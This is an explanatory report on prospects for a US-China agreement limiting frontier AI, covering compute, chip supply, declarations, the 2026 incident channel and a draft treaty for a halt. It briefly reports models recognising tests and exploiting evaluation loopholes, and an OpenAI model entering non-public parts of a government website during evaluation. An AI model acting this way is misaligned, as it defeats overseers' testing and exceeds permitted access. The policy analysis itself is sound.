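# International agreement on advanced AI: the case for it, the precedents, and why it may become harder to reach

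## What is frontier AI, and what would make an agreement on it possible?

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit states, above all the United States and China, to limit or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. The two governments already talk about AI. Proposals for going further range from a direct line for warning of accidents to a verified halt on training new systems. Supporters point to dangers that no country can contain alone. Opponents doubt that rivals would comply, or that the safety gained would be worth the benefits lost. Some supporters think that states could reach a deal now but may be unable to later, while others expect a deal to become easier.

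Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A general-purpose system can write, program, analyse and plan, unlike one that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Much of the concern is about where this work leads, particularly superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive.

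Current AI systems are already capable enough to matter to governments. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading US developers, announced that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly gaining the skills needed for AI research itself, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. But models' abilities are still uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard set for an employee.

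### How developers make and run a frontier model

To build a frontier model, developers first need specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They install these chips in data centres, and the processing power the chips supply is called compute. It is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, roughly what a million US homes use, and take about two years to build.

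The developer uses these chips to train a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, or weight, and the weights determine what the model can do. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower material and rewards good outputs, such as answers that people prefer or computer code that passes a test. Finally, the developer connects the model to filters, web access and other software, and deploys the result inside the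 company or to customers.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The total spent on training is the standard measure of a training run's size, and it follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

The largest known training run as of mid-2026, for SpaceXAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If the developer achieves 40 per cent of that, 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days for a run of this size, and a site with the capacity of Colossus 2 would need about ten days. Many proposals state their limits in FLOP because a given number of operations requires a certain number of chips working for a certain time,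 and inspectors can count chips.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. Some of the growth in compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability, because better data or post-training can make one model much more capable than another that used the same compute.

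Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the same kinds of chips as training but doesn't change the model's weights. Each answer takes very little compute compared with the training run, but with around a billion users the total is large. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training. Most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. States could agree to halt new training and leave existing services running, but a treaty that covered only final training runs would miss much of the research.

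Since late 2024 the boundary has become less clear. Developers now build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more compute when they run. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that many tasks that are impossible for a model at low effort become achievable when it can use enough computing power. The size of the training run is therefore a less reliable guide to what a model can do than it once was.

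All this spending produces a file of weights that is easy to copy. Some developers keep their weights closed and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish "open-weight" models for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall weights once they are published, and users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones. Capabilities also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it requires a better model to imitate, but it helps others catch up faster.

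### The companies and the chip supply chain

Five US developers account for most frontier work. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that each had in use at the end of 2025 carry wide margins:

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
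| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so an agreement that bound only them would not cover many of the chips.

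Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading US developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Every frontier model since 2023 on Epoch AI's index has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

How far Chinese models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. CAISI used a method from the scoring of school examinations, which gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. Using results from 35 models and 16 sets of tasks, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek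 V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The gap looked closer to two months on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public, although CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

More recent figures also vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores, and put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. All these comparisons use released models, but US companies hold others back, as the cryptography announcement showed. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese system may therefore be larger than these figures suggest, or smaller if Chinese companies also hold models back.

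The two countries are further apart in chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The United States uses this concentration to restrict what China can buy, and its controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive in China. China's top developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that even if the Chinese chipmaker Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

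### The dangers that an agreement would address

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for this. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability until after release. Its evidence dates from before December 2025. The gains that Kinniment and colleagues have since measured are directly relevant, because a system that can do AI research can help build its successors with less human involvement.

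Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI, for instance in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. The evidence for this risk is firmer. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests on a simulated, well-defended computer network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same result. But users of an open-weight model can switch off its safeguards themselves. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches what closed models could do about half a year earlier.

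Fear of falling behind could lead to war between rivals. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI might attack the rival's data centres or sabotage its research while it still can. Pruet and colleagues give undersea sensing as an example of how such an advantage might arise. If AI made progress in this field ten times faster from 2030, navies would have a century's worth of advances by 2040, and missile submarines, which must stay hidden to be an effective deterrent, might no longer be safe.

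Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about this danger in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. James Fearon argues that AI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, since no one could test a disarming first strike and the defender has many countermeasures. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still start a war. Miles Brundage blames the speed of the race, which encourages cutting corners on safety. Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period when neither side knows what the other has, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. If Kreps is right, an agreement that slowed AI without making each side's work more visible to the other could make war more likely.

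Power would become extremely concentrated if a very small group controlled AI systems that others could not match. That group might be a government or a company. National security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried about authoritarian states using AI for pervasive surveillance and the suppression of dissent. Chatham House, a London policy institute, observes that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private firms make the most consequential decisions about AI. Measures against concentration of power can conflict with measures against misuse. Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely but gives criminals the same tools, while confining frontier work to a few guarded sites makes those tools harder for criminals to get but concentrates power.

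### The window for cooperation

People who say that time is short often speak of a "window" without defining it. In this report, the working definition of the window for cooperation is the period when the main states want an agreement, can check that others keep it, can bear the burdens it imposes, and can still use it to change the outcome.

An agreement is wanted when Washington and Beijing each prefer it to continued competition. Other states matter too, but those two could wreck any deal. It is checkable when each side can detect a serious breach early enough to respond. At present, detection depends heavily on the scale of frontier training, because a gigawatt data centre is hard to hide and the chips come from few suppliers. An agreement is affordable when each government can bear, at home, the loss of everything it gives up by complying, including economic growth, public services and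 military uses. It is still consequential if what it limits has not already happened. For example, a ban on training a certain kind of model achieves little once thousands of people have downloaded one.

All four conditions must hold at the same time, but each is a matter of degree, and how fully each must be met depends on what states are trying to agree on. A hotline for reporting accidents needs hardly any checking and costs almost nothing, whereas a halt on training needs a great deal of trust and inspection. States may therefore be able to agree on modest measures at a time when they can't agree on ambitious ones.

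Writers often conflate two meanings of the word. One is an opening created by events, such as an accident, an attack or a change of leadership, that suddenly makes governments willing to act. Chatham House describes this kind of opening when it suggests that durable governance of AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, once the political damage from inaction clearly outweighs the burden of coordination. Such openings can recur, and they mostly affect whether states want a deal.

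The word can also mean feasibility that declines as the technology spreads. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, so the hardware cost of a training run of fixed size falls by roughly a third each year. Distillation and methods for training across scattered data centres reduce the need for one large site. These trends affect whether an agreement can be verified and would still matter, whatever governments want.

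Governments can be willing to sign an agreement at a time when it can't be enforced, or unwilling when it could be. In 2026 AI chips are still concentrated enough to help inspectors, but Chatham House judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China. A disaster some years from now might persuade both governments to sign, but by then dangerous models could already be on private servers in dozens of countries.

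## What have the United States, China and the United Nations agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. According to the US Treasury Secretary, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these agreements is a treaty or limits the systems that either country may build. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it. A declaration or a summit summary is a political commitment, which a government can abandon without breaking the law, though doing so would do some damage to its reputation. Almost everything that states have agreed on frontier AI is a political commitment of this kind.

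### Declarations from 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to work together to understand the risks. The declaration is not binding and includes no limits or inspections.

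Other texts followed quickly, and *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces many of them. The G7 group of wealthy democracies wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which covers matters such as testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. In 2024 the United States was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. The convention deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China took no part in it. Washington sought exemptions for private companies, which do most frontier AI work in the United States.

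The most specific early agreement between the United States and China concerned nuclear weapons. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met that November, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment with no means of verification, but the wording was narrow and both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting.

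Political support for AI safety weakened in 2025. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, the United States and Britain refused to sign the non-binding closing statement, which China signed. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Kraus attributes the wider shift partly to the Trump administration, but also to industry lobbying and fear of falling behind, since France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models well before Trump's election. In June 2025, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

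### The United Nations and the call for red lines

UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and do not bind member states. The first major one on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024, had the support of all 193 members, including China. A few months later the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and the United States supported it.

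In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules or inspect anything, and their mandate excludes military AI.

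The United States has opposed even this. In September 2025 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can still work without American support, but much of the frontier AI work it studies takes place inside American companies.

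The most ambitious appeal from outside government has been the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, and more than 70 organisations signed it. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or be used to do, and to enforce them strongly. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

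The appeal did not bind any state, and governments have not reached the agreement it asked for. With less than four weeks left, they would need a sudden reversal in Washington to do so. The nearest equivalents are the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which predates the appeal, and the understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported in November 2026. Each covers only one kind of use and has no enforcement.

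### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China resumed direct talks in 2026. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by a US president in nine years. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more practical framework for strategic talks.

By September, public debate on the subject had become much more urgent. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had all called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. Neither government welcomed this at first. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called similar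 warnings from Anthropic's chief executive "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

The tone then softened. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two delegations also discussed AI. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the negotiators kept US export controls on chips out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

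It accepted within the week. Xi was in Washington on a state visit from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published its own account of the results. The passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes in full, are only a few lines long and nearly identical, but they differ in some details:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
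| Subject | risks and benefits of "SI" | risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House uses it to mean AI in general, not only superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government's text doesn't use it. For now the difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could matter in a dispute. For example, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was not "super intelligent" in the ordinary sense.

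The dates differ slightly. China's wording requires a meeting during November, while the American wording allows an exchange at any time up to then. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments counted the September discussion as part of the series. China's Commerce Ministry called that discussion the first dialogue on AI between the two sides, which leaves out the Geneva talks under Biden.

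Neither passage mentions a limit on training, computing power or the release of models. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, although some analysts valued the working groups it produced. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Trump told reporters at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

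### What the incident channel lacks

If a US company lost control of a model that then attacked computers in China, an early message through the incident channel could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack by the US government. Some commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

So far the public knows only that the channel is supposed to exist. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they must report, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries also lack a shared understanding of how to respond, so one could still misread a technical failure as hostile.

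A recent case shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for reporting incidents. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' individual records. The incident did no known damage and did not affect China, so Washington would not have to report it under a rule limited to direct harm to the other country, but would under a broader rule covering any frontier model that acts outside its permitted bounds.

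Discoveries are even harder to deal with. The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December could affect security in both countries, even though they were not accidents. A government that learned of such a weakness would have reason to warn its rival, but also reason to keep quiet and use it. Unless the two sides agree in advance how to handle such cases, each will probably report only what it doesn't mind revealing.

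Some people close to the Chinese side have thought about these gaps in detail. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reported on the plans for November after speaking to people involved in China's negotiations. The account, which has links to Chinese state media, said that time had been very short in September and that the negotiators had left specific questions for the next round. It described three:

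- a common way of classifying risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control
- rules for reporting, including which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report
- a wider discussion in which other countries have a voice

The second item would make using the channel closer to an obligation, because a government that stayed silent would face consequences. Bessent published a different agenda. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

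The two agendas are compatible, but exchanging test methods could be sensitive. A rival could also use a good test of whether a model can break into computer networks to measure its own progress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could prevent even that.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the new chip rules

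Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power without importing hardware and so without breaching the older export controls. The H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

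According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate in preventing security risks and to keep AI under human control.

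The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He considered this one of the trip's main achievements. The agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

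It is unclear how much the agreement adds. Bessent described its scope in at least two ways in the same interview, saying at one point that humans had to take part in "any military decisions" and at another that the rule applied to major military actions. He did not define "major" or explain whether a human must make the decision or merely approve a machine's recommendation. The report also relies on his word. China's Foreign Ministry recorded Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account, as EconoTimes describes it, contained no specific safety mechanism. The 2024 statement was narrower, but it appears in both governments' public accounts.

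Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military use. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. He believes the United States can restrict China's access to chips while cooperating with it on safety. This may well be true for an incident channel, since both sides benefit from warnings regardless of the chip trade. The two would be much harder to separate in an agreement to limit computing power, because chips would be what the two sides were negotiating over. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already see the new restrictions as a test of the improved relationship.

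### China's stated position

China's official documents have been fairly consistent since October 2023, when Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have an equal right to develop and use it. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, a clear reference to US export controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Xi returned to these themes at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 and called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

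During the September visit, Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Rivals can discuss misuse more easily than loss of control, because neither wants criminals or terrorists to have powerful tools and neither has to admit that its own companies may be building something unsafe. Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That language suggests that Beijing wants AI to develop under agreed rules and is not asking for a pause.

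In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a more alarmed essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

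The essay is evidence that people near the top of the party take loss of control seriously, or at least let others say so in the party's name, but it doesn't commit the government to anything. China can also easily support global rules while the United States opposes them, because it doesn't have to show what it would give up. An American offer of mutual limits, with inspections in China, would be a harder test of that support, but the United States has not made one.

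### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the round of dialogue planned for November took place. On 8 October a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge, as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A week later Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as scheduled for that month and argued that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system.

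Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, and the American wording required only that an exchange occur by November. If they did count it, the two sides have met the schedule without the detailed work on definitions and reporting that Yuyuan Tantian described. They may instead have postponed the round, or held it without announcing it.

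The next opportunity is the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), and it would be their fourth meeting of the year. One theme listed in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) is support for "super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone", which emphasises spreading the technology. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Their most pressing unfinished business is trade, since they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of their tariff truce.

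## What would a stronger agreement contain?

Proposals for a stronger agreement range from sharing safety research, which would leave every company free to build what it likes, to a single international project with a monopoly on frontier AI. Ordered by how much states would have to give up, the main ones are:

| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
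| Shared safety research | Nothing | Each government, for its own researchers | The other side stops sharing |
| Common testing | Release of models that fail agreed tests | National testing bodies | Penalties under national law |
| Red lines | Particular uses or abilities of AI | Governments jointly, with enforcement at home | Public blame, or sanctions if the text provides for them |
| Tools for pacing | Nothing until governments use them | Not settled | Not settled |
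| Verified slowdown | How fast AI becomes more capable | Mainly the United States and China | The rival stops complying or disables data centres |
| Halt | Large training runs and the research behind them | A council led by the United States and China | Sanctions, then seizure or force |
| Joint international project | All frontier work outside the project | The project's member states | As for a halt |

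The slowdown and the halt have detailed designs. Most of the others are looser ideas, and the table gives the form they would probably take.

### Research, testing and red lines

Shared safety research would require the smallest concessions from governments. American and Chinese researchers could work together on problems such as detecting a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But safety research often makes models more useful, so each government would have to decide which results might help its rival catch up.

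Under common testing, both countries would run the same tests on new models and compare the results. In a stronger version, neither would allow the release of a model that failed. Each would first need reliable testing at home, and the United States is moving toward this. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. But Beijing would have little reason to trust auditors chosen by American companies. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen cooperation, because governments can make safety commitments with more confidence when they can confirm each other's.

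Some red lines, such as a ban on mass surveillance, limit how people use AI, and a government can respect them and still own the technology. Others limit what a system is able to do, such as copy itself without permission. These are harder to enforce because an outsider has to examine the model to know whether its developer has complied.

### Tools for pacing

Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances, without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research. They argued that the leading companies think they may be close to automating this research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or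 control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow them all at once.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among others, and the number later rose to 1,171. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The request has support near the top of all four companies, although an employee's signature does not commit the employer to anything.

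The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development if necessary, but some news coverage made the request sound stronger. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described staff urging the government to slow development. Some signatories do want a slowdown, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment that survival depends on it. But the statement they all signed leaves open when to use that ability, who would decide, and what to do about a company that refused.

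Anthropic had taken a similar position as a company in June 2026, when it called for an option to slow or pause AI development. Such an option is useful only if someone prepares it in advance, because governments could hardly locate the world's AI chips and agree on inspections during an emergency.

### A draft treaty for a halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, want to go much further. They doubt that developers will learn how to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and they regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains their draft of a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, which might take decades.

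For legal purposes, they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under the treaty any unauthorised work beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build it. The main limits apply to training compute, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
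|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not substantially retrain them. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin for better algorithms, and describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

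The next step is to bring the chips together. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The figure fits the training thresholds. At low numerical precision, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the owner achieves half of that, a run at the lower threshold takes:

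10²² ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about two years, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could easily reach the lower threshold but would struggle to reach the upper one. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models for customers. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

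Limits on compute would weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than six years a run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve as much as the Grok 4 run did. States would therefore ban or control research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster AI chips. Teaching, publishing or funding prohibited research would also be illegal. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 researchers, which they think is few enough to follow.

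An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body under the council would track chips, classify research and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

A government that suspected a breach would first ask the accused state for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment, and the others would agree not to retaliate. The same would apply to countries that had never joined.

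A serious weakness of this procedure is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, because the council acts by consensus. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other breaking the agreement, and on a threat of force that is far less credible against a nuclear power than against a small country. A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, but Scher and colleagues accept that this might not restrain a determined government. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

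They also admit that the treaty would have major drawbacks. The world would forgo benefits from more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could expose secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and centralise chips, though Scher and colleagues see a greater danger of tyranny in a race that might leave a handful of people in control of the first superintelligence. Whether to accept these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. A reader who puts the chance of extinction far below 10 per cent, or who expects safety methods to keep up, could reasonably reject the treaty.

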